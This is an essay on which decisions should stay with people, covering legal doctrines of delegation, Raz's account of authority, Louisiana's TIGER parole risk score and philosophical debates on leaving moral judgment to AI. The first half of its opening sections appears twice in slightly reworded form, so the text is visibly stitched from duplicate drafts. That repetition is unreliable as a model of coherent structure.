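# Decisions that should stay with people: how cultures and ethical traditions draw the line

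## What makes a decision non-delegable

A non-delegable decision is one that a particular person or body must make itself, even if a substitute could decide as well or better. A juror who finds the evidence confusing cannot send a more capable friend to deliberate instead, and someone who has wronged a neighbour cannot hire a better speaker to repent for them. Religious, communal and legal traditions all contain such rules. Many are much older than computers, and their makers had in mind human substitutes such as deputies, agents and junior officials. The rules are now relevant to machines too, because software can score a prisoner or rank a patient.

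Delegating a decision means giving another person or a machine the power to settle it. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which also covers getting help.

### Advising, deciding and carrying out

A patient who agrees to an operation on a doctor's advice, and has a surgeon perform it, has not delegated the decision. If the patient had instead told the doctor to "do whatever you think best", the doctor would have been the one deciding.

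Offices blur these stages, but separating them can matter a great deal. In the early 1970s the British government could detain people in Northern Ireland without trial if it suspected them of terrorism. Ministers of three ranks could sign a detention order, but the power to make one arose only "where it appears to the Secretary of State", the most senior of them, that the person was a suspect. On 21 July 1973 a junior minister signed an order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had looked at the case. The junior minister was entitled to sign the order, but in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether anyone entitled to make the decision had made it.

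### Task, authority and responsibility

Someone who delegates may hand over the task (the work), the authority (the power to settle the matter) or the responsibility (having to answer for the result). These can be handed over separately, and the law has doctrines for more than one combination.

The common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted it, recognises a "non-delegable duty". The name is misleading, because whoever owes the duty can pass the work to someone else but cannot pass on the liability. In a case that reached the House of Lords in the 1980s, a man lost his leg on a tug because the captain moved off without waiting for the signal that the ropes were safely aboard. The man's employer argued that it could not be liable because the captain worked for a different company. The Lords held it liable anyway, because it owed its workers a safe system of work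 and had not provided one. A South African court reasoned the same way about an owner who hired a contractor to demolish buildings beside a public road.

Under the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds delegated authority may not pass it on. If a legislature gives a power to a particular board, the board may not give it to a contractor, because the legislature chose the board. British officials discovered in the 2000s that the Housing Corporation, a public body that funded and regulated housing associations, had been delegating its statutory functions without lawful authority for 40 years. Whatever the quality of the resulting decisions, the people who made them had lacked the authority to do so, and Parliament had to pass an act in 2006 to legalise the delegation retroactively.

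A modern government could not function if the maxim were applied strictly, and British courts have relaxed it for ministers. In 1943 a company called Carltona complained that a civil servant had decided to requisition its factory, rather than the commissioners named in the regulations. The judges rejected the complaint. Ministers' functions, Lord Greene wrote, were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Under what lawyers now call the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts as the minister's own. The official takes on both the task and the practical authority, but the minister remains responsible and answers to Parliament for the decision.

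A promise that "a human remains responsible" for an automated system establishes who will answer for its mistakes but leaves open who makes the decisions. Diplomats negotiating over weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control", which doesn't distinguish between the two, and this is one reason people disagree about what it means.

### Three kinds of reason

People who object to delegating a decision may have quite different grounds, and the grounds behave differently when the substitute gets better.

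One reason not to delegate a decision is that the substitute would make it less competently. For example, a hospital may forbid first-year doctors to discharge patients on their own. This reason no longer applies once the substitute has improved enough, and if the substitute becomes better than the person it replaces, competence becomes a reason to delegate.

A reason from standing concerns who has the right or the office to decide. A retired judge may know the law better than the judge on the bench but still cannot pass sentence. Greater skill does not give someone standing, but the people entitled to transfer it can do so, for instance by reappointing the retired judge.

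Some decisions can't be delegated because the act loses its point when someone else performs it. Apologies and vows are the usual examples. However skilled or properly authorised the substitute is, a vow that somebody else has chosen for me is hardly mine. Some philosophers think moral judgment is partly like this and distrust moral deference, which means adopting a moral view on another's word without seeing the reasons for oneself.

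In practice, objections to delegating a decision usually mix concerns about competence, standing and the act itself, and the people who raise them don't always know which concern they hold. A rough test is to imagine that the substitute decides perfectly, and then that it has also been properly appointed. An objection that disappears at the first step was about competence, one that disappears only at the second was about standing, and whatever remains is about the act itself.

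### Raz on authority and its exception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential modern account of when to follow someone else's decision. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, had argued in 1970 that nothing could, because every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own moral assessment each time they act. If Wolff is right, every moral decision is non-delegable.

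Raz thought this a mistake about what authority is for. People already have reasons to act before anyone gives them orders, such as a reason to pay a fair share towards common goods. They are often bad at working out what those reasons require, through ignorance, bias or weak resolve. Raz's normal justification thesis holds that an authority is legitimate when its subjects would better follow the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by working from those reasons directly. Raz also held that an authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to its subjects, and that a directive replaces those reasons in the subject's deliberation, whereas advice is only added to them. Following an authority is therefore delegation, unlike taking advice, because the subject stops weighing the matter.

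Raz said that people who accept an authority do not thereby give up thinking. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes his comparison of authorities to advice and technical devices, all of which people use because they themselves judge them worth using.

Raz made an exception, which he called the independence condition. The argument for following an authority holds only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates this with a team of government psychologists who could direct a man named Alf to better friends than he would pick alone. It would still be better for Alf to pick. The same may be true of choosing a present for a parent, even if a friend has better taste. By contrast, Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, imagines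 a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. Kirby thinks the condition mainly protects autonomy, because people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects and relationships, which nobody else can do for them.

A decision is non-delegable when it matters more that a particular person or body makes it than that it comes out right. This definition generalises the exception slightly, and it is the clearest one available.

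Raz's independence condition, though, concerns people deciding for themselves. A judge or a village council decides for others, so generalising the condition means replacing "oneself" with "whoever the decision belongs to", and the account leaves open who that is. Stephen Darwall raised a version of this objection. Suppose a client would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions than by making her own investments. On Raz's test, the adviser seems to have authority over her. But the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey, and she does not owe the adviser an explanation if she refuses. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without the authority having a matching right to her obedience. One can also answer for Raz that the independence condition covers how a client arranges her life. I think neither reply removes the difficulty for reserved decisions,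 since Darwall's example shows that being able to get better results does not by itself give someone the right to decide.

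## What makes a decision non-delegable

A non-delegable decision is one that a particular person or body must make itself, even if a substitute could decide as well or better. A juror who finds the evidence confusing cannot send a more capable friend to deliberate instead, and someone who has wronged a neighbour cannot hire a better speaker to be sorry in their place. Religious, communal and legal traditions all contain such rules. Many are much older than computers, and the people who made them had human substitutes in mind, such as deputies, agents and junior officials. The rules are now relevant to machines too, because software can score prisoners and rank patients.

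Delegating a decision means giving another person or a machine the power to settle it. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, which also covers getting help.

### Advising, deciding and carrying out

Suppose a doctor recommends an operation, the patient agrees, and a surgeon performs it. The patient has relied on one person for advice and another for surgery, but has not delegated the decision. If the patient had instead told the doctor to "do whatever you think best", the doctor would have been making the decision.

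Offices blur these stages, but the distinction between them can matter a great deal. In the early 1970s the British government could detain people in Northern Ireland without trial if it suspected them of terrorism. Ministers of three different ranks could sign a detention order, but one could be made only "where it appears to the Secretary of State", the most senior of them, that the person was suspected of terrorism. On 21 July 1973 a junior minister signed an order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. No evidence showed that the Secretary of State had ever looked at the case. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the junior minister, who was entitled to sign the order, was also entitled to make the decision behind it.

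### Task, authority and responsibility

Someone who delegates may hand over the task (the work itself), the authority (the power to settle the matter) or the responsibility (having to answer for the result). Each can be handed over without the others, and the law has doctrines for several of the combinations.

The term "non-delegable duty" in the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted it, is misleading, because someone with such a duty can delegate the work but not the liability. In a case that reached the House of Lords in the 1980s, a man lost his leg on a tug because the captain moved off without waiting for the signal that the ropes were safely aboard. The captain worked for a different company, and the man's employer argued that it could not be liable for somebody else's employee. The Lords held the employer liable because it owed its workers a safe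 system of work and there had been none. A South African court reasoned in much the same way about a defendant who had hired a contractor to demolish some buildings and owed a duty to protect people on the road.

Under the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds delegated power may not pass it on. If a legislature gives a power to a particular board, the board may not give it to a contractor, because the legislature chose the board. In the 2000s it emerged that Britain's Housing Corporation, a public body that funded and regulated housing associations, had been delegating its statutory functions without lawful authority for 40 years. The problem was who had made the decisions, regardless of how good they were, and Parliament had to pass an act in 2006 to legalise the delegation retroactively.

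A modern government could not function if the maxim were applied strictly, and British courts apply it less strictly to ministers. In a 1943 case, a company called Carltona complained that a civil servant had decided to requisition its factory, when the regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works. The judges sided with the civil servant. Lord Greene wrote that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Under what lawyers now call the Carltona principle, an official has the practical authority to make a decision, but it counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

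A promise that "a human remains responsible" for an automated system specifies who will answer for its mistakes, but not who decides. The phrase "meaningful human control", used in diplomatic negotiations over weapons, conflates the two, which is one reason people dispute its meaning.

### Three kinds of reason

People who object to delegating a decision may have quite different grounds, and the grounds behave differently when the substitute gets better.

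One reason not to delegate a decision is that the substitute would make it less competently. For example, a hospital may forbid first-year doctors to discharge patients on their own. This reason no longer applies once the substitute is as competent as the person it replaces, and if the substitute is more competent, that is a reason to delegate.

Some reasons against delegating a decision concern standing, meaning who has the right or the office to make it. A retired judge may know the law better than the judge on the bench but still cannot pass sentence, and greater skill would not change that. Standing can change if the people entitled to grant it do so, for instance by reappointing the retired judge.

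Some decisions cannot be delegated because the act itself loses its point when someone else performs it. Apologies and vows are the usual examples. Even a skilled or formally appointed substitute does not help, because a vow that somebody else chose is hardly the vower's own. Some philosophers think moral judgment is partly like this and distrust moral deference, which means adopting a moral view on another's word without seeing the reasons for oneself.

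In practice, objections to delegation usually mix these grounds, and the people who make them don't always know which they hold. A rough test is to imagine that the substitute decides perfectly, and then that the right people have also appointed it. If an objection disappears at the first step, it was about competence. If it disappears at the second, it was about standing. Any objection that remains is about the act itself.

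### Raz on authority and its exception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential modern account of when to follow someone else's decision. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, argued in 1970 that nothing could, because every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own moral assessment each time they act. If Wolff is right, every moral decision is non-delegable.

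Raz thought this was a mistake about what authority is for. People already have reasons to act before anyone gives them orders, such as reasons to pay a fair share towards common goods. They are often bad at working out what those reasons require, through ignorance, bias or weak resolve. On Raz's account, an authority is normally legitimate when its subjects would act better on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by working from those reasons directly. He called this the normal justification thesis. He also held that an authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to its subjects, and that a directive replaces those reasons in the subject's deliberation, whereas advice is only added to them. Following an authority is therefore a form of delegation, unlike taking advice, because the subject stops weighing the matter.

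Raz said that people do not give up thinking by deferring to an authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes his comparison of authorities to advice and technical devices, all of which people use because they are worth using in their own judgment.

Raz's independence condition limits the argument for following an authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of government psychologists who could direct Alf to better friends than he would pick alone, though it would still be better for Alf to pick. It may also be better to choose a parent's present oneself, even if a friend has better taste. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives a contrasting example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable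 water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. Kirby thinks the main purpose of the condition is to protect autonomy, because people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects and relationships, and nobody else can do that for them.

The exception, generalised a little, gives the clearest available definition of a non-delegable decision. A decision is non-delegable when it matters more that a particular person or body makes it than that it comes out right.

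Raz's independence condition concerns people deciding for themselves. To extend it to a judge or a village council, who decide for others, "oneself" has to become "whoever the decision belongs to", and the account does not settle who that is. Stephen Darwall raised a related objection. If a client would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions than by choosing her own investments, the adviser seems to have authority over her on Raz's test. But the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey, and she is not accountable to the adviser if she refuses. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without the authority having a matching right to her obedience. A defender of Raz can also say that the independence condition covers how a client arranges her life. Even so, Darwall's example makes it hard to believe that better results alone give anyone a right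 to decide.

Weighing correctness against deciding for oneself seems to require a common scale. Raz also conceded that there may often be none, in which case it is undetermined whether the person is subject to the authority. Placani adds that people in that position cannot know whether an authority is legitimate, although Raz required that they be able to know it. The definition therefore probably won't classify every decision as delegable or non-delegable.

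### A parole board and a risk score

A parole board decides whether a prisoner can be released before their sentence ends. Suppose a computer program gives the board a score for how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. The table shows which uses of the score would still be acceptable under each objection to delegating the decision.

| Use of the score | Objection from competence | Objection from standing | Objection from the act itself |
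|---|---|---|---|
| The board reads it as information | Open, if it improves the board's judgment | Open | Open |
| It stands unless the board overrides it | Open, if the overrides do more good than harm | Open, if the board has a real power to override | Doubtful, unless the board considers each case |
| The board signs whatever result it gives | Open, if the score beats the board | Open in form only | Closed |
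| It takes effect and no one signs | Open, if the score beats the board | Closed, unless those entitled to do so have moved the power | Closed |

If only competence matters, the score's accuracy determines how it may be used. A sufficiently accurate score may take any of these roles, and an inaccurate one should be kept out of the file because it might mislead. If standing matters, the board must do more than sign the decision, for the reason that came up in the Adams case. The objection from the act itself depends on what a parole hearing is for. One view is that prisoners should be able to put their case to people whose minds they might change.

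Louisiana has tried several of these arrangements in its parole system. Its corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built a scoring tool called TIGER to work out what classes or counselling prisoners needed. According to LSU, the parole board's previous 13-question tool was right 62% of the time, not much better than a coin flip. From 2018, TIGER scores were part of the parole process. The investigative newsroom ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News reported that in 2021 the board considered Alonzo Allen, whom the tool rated a moderate risk. A warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Other members in those years refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, although on paper they too were treating it as information.

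A law that took effect in August 2024 barred moderate- and high-risk prisoners from a hearing. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with the same score as Allen and a similar record, learned by letter two months before his scheduled hearing that he was no longer eligible. TIGER is based mostly on a prisoner's past, such as his age at first arrest, and it took no account of anything Alexander had done in prison to reform. A bad score is enough to rule a prisoner out, but one with a good score must still go before the board.

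In Alexander's case, legislators chose the rule and the tool's designers chose what to count, but nobody decided about Alexander himself. Keith Jones, a former parole board member, asked, "Why have a parole board?" As an argument that the decision belongs to the board, this is weaker than it sounds, because a legislature can ordinarily cut back a board's powers (some legal scholars doubt that it may do so for people already serving their sentences). Pearl Wise, another former member, said that prisoners deserved the chance to show they had changed. That objection would still apply even if the score were better and the law properly passed. ProPublica later counted 185 people paroled by the board in the governor's first two years, against 858 in the two years before. The score explains only part of the drop, since the same overhaul required unanimous votes and longer clean records, and the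 pool of eligible prisoners had already been shrinking.

Suppose a board can override the score and does so in 3 of 1,000 cases. Legally, the board decides every case, but the override rate alone is not enough to tell whether it does so in practice. A board that studied every file and agreed with the score 997 times would have the same rate as one that opened only three files, because those prisoners had persistent lawyers, and overrode the score in each.

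A tool that is right 62% of the time gets about 380 in 1,000 prisoners wrong, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 50 wrong. A board that overrides the tool three times in 1,000 can correct at most three of those errors. The board may not be at fault, since it can't see the future either. But its job is wider than prediction. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on Louisiana's parole board, looked at disciplinary records, completed courses and whether the warden or the victims supported release. It would be odd for people who weighed all that to agree with the tool 997 times in 1,000.

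How the board would have handled a wrong score is better evidence. An auditor could put altered scores in some files and count how many the members catch, or have the members write down a view before they see the score. If the members don't catch the altered scores, the people who built the tool and set the cutoff between low and moderate risk are deciding nearly every case, and the board is carrying out their decisions.

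### Five questions for every tradition

Claims that a decision must stay with someone come in very different forms, from a line of statute to a ritual rule. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Which decision may not pass to a substitute?
2. To whom does it belong?
3. Why: competence, standing, or the act itself?
4. What help may that person or body accept?
5. What follows if someone else decides anyway?

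In the Adams case, the Secretary of State personally had to decide whether to suspect a named person of terrorism and so detain him. The UK Supreme Court based this requirement mainly on standing, which it inferred from the wording of the law. An earlier judge had denied that the seriousness of a power could ever determine whether a minister must use it in person, but Lord Kerr, who wrote the 2020 judgment, thought seriousness was one consideration among others. The burden was not too great, since a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, had considered every such order himself. A junior minister could help by signing the order. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) records that the order was invalid because the decision had been delegated, which made Adams's detention unlawful, along with his two convictions for trying to escape from it. The Housing Corporation also delegated unlawfully,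 for 40 years, but Parliament passed an act that validated what it had done.

Judges and ministers in the UK disagree about whether the law reserves such decisions to senior ministers, even though they work within one legal tradition and were reading the same few lines. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal unanimously held in 2018 that it does not, before the Supreme Court took the other view. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government called the Supreme Court's interpretation "erroneous" and proposed clauses that would treat a junior minister's order as the Secretary of State's own. It was still arguing for them in the debate of 19 May 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

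Countries do not correspond to cultures. The maxim against passing on delegated power appears in Indian and American law and in the canon law of the Catholic Church, whose members live in nearly every country. A national survey average combines answers from people of several faiths and of none, and a United Nations vote records one government's instructions to its diplomats.

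## Philosophical arguments for and against reserving moral judgment to people

Courts usually ask who may make a decision under a particular law, while philosophers have asked more generally whether judgments about right and wrong should stay with people, however good the alternatives become. Most arguments that they should are responses to computers, though they draw heavily on Aristotle and Kant.

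### Weizenbaum's question

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a chatbot called Eliza, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions. He thought of it mainly as a parody. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him for privacy while she talked to it, and that articles in medical journals proposed using improved versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. Weizenbaum wondered how therapists saw their work if they could hand so much of it to a program.

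In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he urged people to stop predicting what computers would be able to do and to ask which tasks they ought not to be given. "Respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems," he wrote. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some human functions, such as therapy, consist partly in one person respecting and understanding another.
2. A computer can produce the right words without respecting or understanding anyone.
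3. Therefore people ought not to substitute computers in these functions, even if the words are just as good.

The premises show that substitution loses something, but the conclusion follows only if that loss outweighs what the patient gains. Someone facing a year on a waiting list might reasonably accept a program that helps a little, even if it has no respect for them. The argument also doesn't specify which functions it covers. People generally don't object to traffic lights, for example, although traffic lights have no respect for drivers. Later philosophers have tried to say more exactly what is lost and when the loss matters.

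### Practical wisdom

Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, means the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could capture it, because applying even the subtlest rules mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgment at all.

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this idea against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out their argument in three steps:

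1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Danaher objected to the first premise, because a machine can learn from large sets of example cases without anyone writing down the principles. Language models have made this objection much stronger. If someone asks a model whether to tell a dying relative about a family quarrel, it will respond to the details of that family, though no programmer wrote a rule for the case. McDowell may well be right about morality, but we can no longer infer much from his point about what machines can do.

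Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, reply that practical wisdom doesn't rest on generalisations any more than on rules, so a machine cannot acquire it by learning patterns from examples. If this means that machines will handle unusual cases badly, it is a prediction that looks weaker with each generation of models. If it means that wisdom is a quality of character, and that giving good answers is not enough to have it, it may be true, but a patient or prisoner could still ask why character matters if the decision is sound. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes a view close to the patient's. It proposes ten functional criteria for judging whether a system is morally competent enough to use, and holds that developers need not first show genuine moral understanding.

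Testing is still a problem, because if nobody can write down what good judgment requires, nobody can write a complete test for it. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. A system could similarly pass 1,000 trial cases by relying on morally irrelevant features that happened to match the right answers. New magistrates are also hard to test fully, but their colleagues have a better idea of how a person is likely to go wrong than of how a machine is.

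### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had a second argument, which would hold even if a machine always chose correctly:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must act for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason involves taking something to count in favour of the act, and machines have no such attitudes.
3. Therefore a machine that selects human targets does not act for the right reasons, which counts against using it.

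"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" compares an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Armies sometimes recruit such people by accident. Recruiting them as a matter of policy would be more troubling, and deploying autonomous weapons would likewise be a matter of policy.

The argument also applies, to some extent, outside war. Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcomes of US patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that adopted these predictions as its rulings might get most cases right. But a company that lost because of who its lawyers were could reasonably say that nobody had applied the law to its case.

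Danaher gives an example of how insisting on good reasons could do harm. A human soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, preferring the soldier for his reasons would mean accepting 200 wrongful attacks instead of 50.

Purves and his co-authors accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection. They also accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to a "smart" landmine that might spare civilians, because it chooses, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*,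 likewise thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have allowed, but still defends the intuition that something is wrong with it.

### Recognition respect

Stephen Darwall, whose financial adviser made trouble for Raz, also described "recognition respect", the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, applies the idea to judges, doctors and others with duties to particular people:

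1. Such people owe recognition respect to those whose lives they decide about.
2. Showing it requires someone to endorse the decision for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for them. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, and an official who only reports its output does not do it.
4. Therefore handing over the decision wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

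Tasioulas makes a similar point about mercy. A human judge who shortens a sentence because of the defendant's terrible childhood may be thinking that their own life could have gone the same way. A machine could pass the same sentence, but it would not express that fellow feeling. He also quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. (Dhami herself would rather have the algorithm.)

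Human judges often fail to give this kind of recognition. A magistrate with a crowded list and three minutes per case may hardly look up. The argument therefore supports having attentive judges, which requiring a human signature does not guarantee. Susienka also claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. A patient considering surgery rightly wants to know how often it works for similar people, and experienced doctors and judges routinely rely on comparisons with earlier cases.

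Another difficulty is that if the defendant is the one owed respect, the defendant can presumably decline it. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to stop them from choosing one. Tasioulas distinguishes three duties that a right to a human decision might create: to let people opt out of automation, to let them appeal to a human, and to keep the decision human regardless of what they want. Recognition respect supports the first two duties much better than the third.

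For the third, we need something like Susienka's other argument, which concerns the people who hand decisions over. She fears that citizens who stop making hard judgments will lose both the ability to make them and the sense that their society's laws are their own responsibility. One defendant's consent wouldn't prevent that loss. Her argument is partly a prediction, though, and she offers little evidence of how large the loss would be.

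### Robbins on evaluations nobody can check

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, sorts the labels that software might attach to a man on camera. "Solitary" and "loitering" describe him. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, which only evaluates. "Suspicious" is a thick one, which describes and evaluates at once. Robbins would let the machine report that the man is solitary and loitering, and have a person decide whether that makes him suspicious. He gives his reasons in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), including this one:

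1. People should delegate an output to a machine only if they can find out how well the machine performs.
2. They can assess an evaluation only by looking at the considerations behind it.
3. Contemporary AI cannot provide those considerations.
4. Therefore people should not delegate evaluations to machines.

The third premise is less convincing now that language models can state reasons for almost any verdict, although it takes further work to find out whether those reasons led to the verdict or were made up to fit it. The same question applies to a human official's written reasons.

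Robbins's argument also depends on a clear line between describing and evaluating, but his own example blurs it, since "loitering" already suggests that the man has no good reason to be there. The Louisiana parole score also mixes prediction with evaluation, because someone chose where "moderate risk" begins. Susienka gives the example of a bank that designs its credit software to avoid risky borrowers, even if this also turns away safe ones. For evaluation to stay with people, they would have to control cutoffs like these as well as the final label.

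Another of his reasons is that machines should not be in a position to change our values. If cameras keep flagging hooded teenagers as suspicious, police officers may come to find hoods suspicious. More fluent machines could make this worse.

### Judgment as something personal

Jesús Torrecilla Pinero makes the most sweeping recent claim, that moral judgment is "constitutively personal", meaning that it must be a person's own to count as judgment. He starts from five axioms: persons differ from things, practical wisdom is irreducible, persons are ends in themselves, responsibility is part of being a person, and persons can start something new. He concludes that AI may help people deliberate, but that delegating moral judgment to it "dissolves the very subject who judges".

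The argument's conclusion is largely built into its axioms. If judgment is by definition something only persons do, then a hospital's software doesn't produce judgment, but the hospital still has to decide whether to use it. The argument also seems to prove too much, because if delegating judgment to a machine dissolves the person who judges, it is unclear why delegating it to a lawyer or a committee would not.

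Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, makes a more modest argument, drawn from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose someone is choosing between being a musician and being an accountant. Neither seems better overall, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, an extra $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". Because neither is best, the chooser has to commit to being one sort of person or another. Software could name a career, but a person who simply obeyed it would give up shaping their own life.

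This argument works well for choices about one's own career or marriage, but less well for a judge, who is deciding about someone else's life. Kozlovski extends it to societies, which must choose, for instance, whether scarce health care should go first to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. On that view, the public should set the priority, but a machine might still apply it to each patient. A person can also commit to letting somebody else choose, as some people do when they ask their parents to find them a spouse.

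### The dispute over moral deference

Philosophers were arguing about moral deference between humans before they turned to machines. Deference is unremarkable on most other subjects. Few people mind trusting a forecaster about rain or, in Matheson's example, a botanist about whether a tree is an elm. Alison Hills gives a less comfortable example. Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

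Sarah McGrath argued that deferring to others on moral questions raises a puzzle for anyone who thinks there are moral facts. If there are, some people are probably better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography".

Hills (2013) answers in *Moral Testimony* that Eleanor may have gained knowledge but lacks moral understanding. Understanding why something is wrong involves abilities such as explaining it in one's own words and working out what to say about a similar but different case. These abilities take practice, as swimming does, and being told the answer rarely supplies them. Moral understanding also affects the worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Understanding matters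 less with a weather forecast, since most of us only want to know whether to take an umbrella. Hills concludes that moral deference is usually less than ideal, though sometimes acceptable.

Robert Howell thinks the problem with deferring to others on moral questions lies in a person's character, since a belief taken on trust may not connect with their feelings, motives and other beliefs. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), he still allows that people who can't easily find the answer themselves should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise they are likely to do something wrong.

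Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral deference is a special problem. People take moral advice constantly. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents, because they know their own interests could sway them. They might also ask because the friend has more practice at spotting unfairness, as some doctors have at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks some examples of deference disturb us for reasons other than the deference itself. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. The example is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, and given that he doesn't, phoning is at least better than guessing.

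David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right can be morally required. *A plea for moral deference* calls the objection that moral experts don't exist both mistaken and confused. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. If that is right, the suspicion should fade when the adviser, human or machine, is plainly better placed.

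Hills's account applies to advice from people as much as from machines, since Eleanor would lack understanding whether a friend or a chatbot told her the answer. It also offers little to the people a decision affects, since a prisoner doesn't gain understanding when the judge has it. Its main lesson is that people should ask AI for reasons and objections on moral questions, then make up their own minds. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes proposals for AI that judges in people's place, which could let their moral faculties atrophy, from proposals for AI that helps them deliberate. Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that with the right accountability, artificial moral agents could even help people develop practical wisdom. Limiting AI to helping people deliberate may be difficult, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025)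 found that advice swayed people even without an argument.

### The case for the more accurate system

The opposing argument starts from the people on the receiving end:

1. People facing a serious decision have a strong claim to a correct and consistent one.
2. In some areas a machine decides more correctly and consistently than humans do, or soon will.
3. Keeping the human in those areas means knowingly imposing extra errors on particular people.
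4. Societies already let experts and officials make moral decisions for others, so there is no general objection to someone else deciding.
5. Therefore, in those areas, the machine should decide.

People's judgments can be extremely inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who call this inconsistency "noise", cite one US judge who admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another who admitted 88%. If the two had similar caseloads, at least 83 in every 100 applicants would have got a different decision from the other judge. For an applicant with a good claim, the choice of judge could decide whether they were sent back to persecution. Delay also does harm, because a right that takes a decade to enforce is worth little to most people. Tasioulas puts the backlog of court cases at 30 million in India and 80 million in Brazil.

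The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes testing AI judges by whether a panel of expert lawyers finds their written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. If they pass, he thinks only an irrational attachment to the familiar would count against using them. Tasioulas said in 2023 that no system was close to passing, but he did not rely on this point, which better systems would eventually make out of date.

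Enthusiasts for algorithms sometimes reduce a task to the part an algorithm can do. A judge deciding on bail considers the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants, but Sunstein, in arguing for algorithms, considers only the risk of absconding or reoffending. Some inconsistency between judges is also legitimate, because reasonable judges can weigh values differently, though it is hard to justify a range from 5% to 88% that way.

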